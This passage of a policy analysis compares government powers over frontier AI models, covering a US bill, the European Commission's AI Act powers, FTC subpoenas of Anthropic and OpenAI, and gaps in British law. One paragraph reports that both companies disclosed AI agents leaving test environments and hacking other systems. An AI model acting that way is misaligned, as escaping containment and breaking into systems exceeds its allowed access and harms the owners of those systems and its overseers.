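These limits would make the power harder to abuse than the measures the government used in 2026. Under the bill, no other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would not have protected Anthropic from the Pentagon's designation, because the Pentagon gave a different reason for it. A court also could not normally review the first order until a final one replaced it, so a company facing a baseless order might lose several weeks of sales.

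Fathom mainly criticizes the bill for giving government too few tools before a catastrophe is imminent. If a verifier found a serious fault that might take a year to become dangerous, the Under Secretary could order another assessment but not a repair. Trahan's November outline would fill this gap by letting officials make developers correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

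The European Commission already has most of these intermediate powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model if necessary. Officials can start with a question and move to stronger measures if the answer is poor, as most safety regulators do.

The Commission may soon use these powers against American developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the companies could rely on that argument for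 an unreleased model. But the Act also requires developers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if it ignored everything that happens before a sale. The investigations could settle whether the Act covers these tests, which matters more than any fine because so many of the known accidents happened during tests.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used a much older consumer protection law to investigate AI companies. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a company that advertised safeguards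 it didn't use, even where no AI law applied.

The commission can thus obtain internal records that no state reporting law would have produced. But consumer law is a poor substitute for a safety regime. The commission normally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and a developer that openly admitted its model was dangerous might not have deceived anyone. The commission's broad powers also let officials choose their targets, which is a concern after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

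Britain has the opposite problem, with strong technical staff but few legal powers. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only when developers cooperate. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee report, *Guardrails for growth*, found gaps in the government's powers to get access to models, require incident reports and stop a dangerous model. Filling only one of these gaps would do little, because the institute can't investigate an accident it never hears about, and a minister who heard of one but had no power to stop the model could only ask the company to withdraw it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter, so the institute will probably depend on developers' cooperation for some time.
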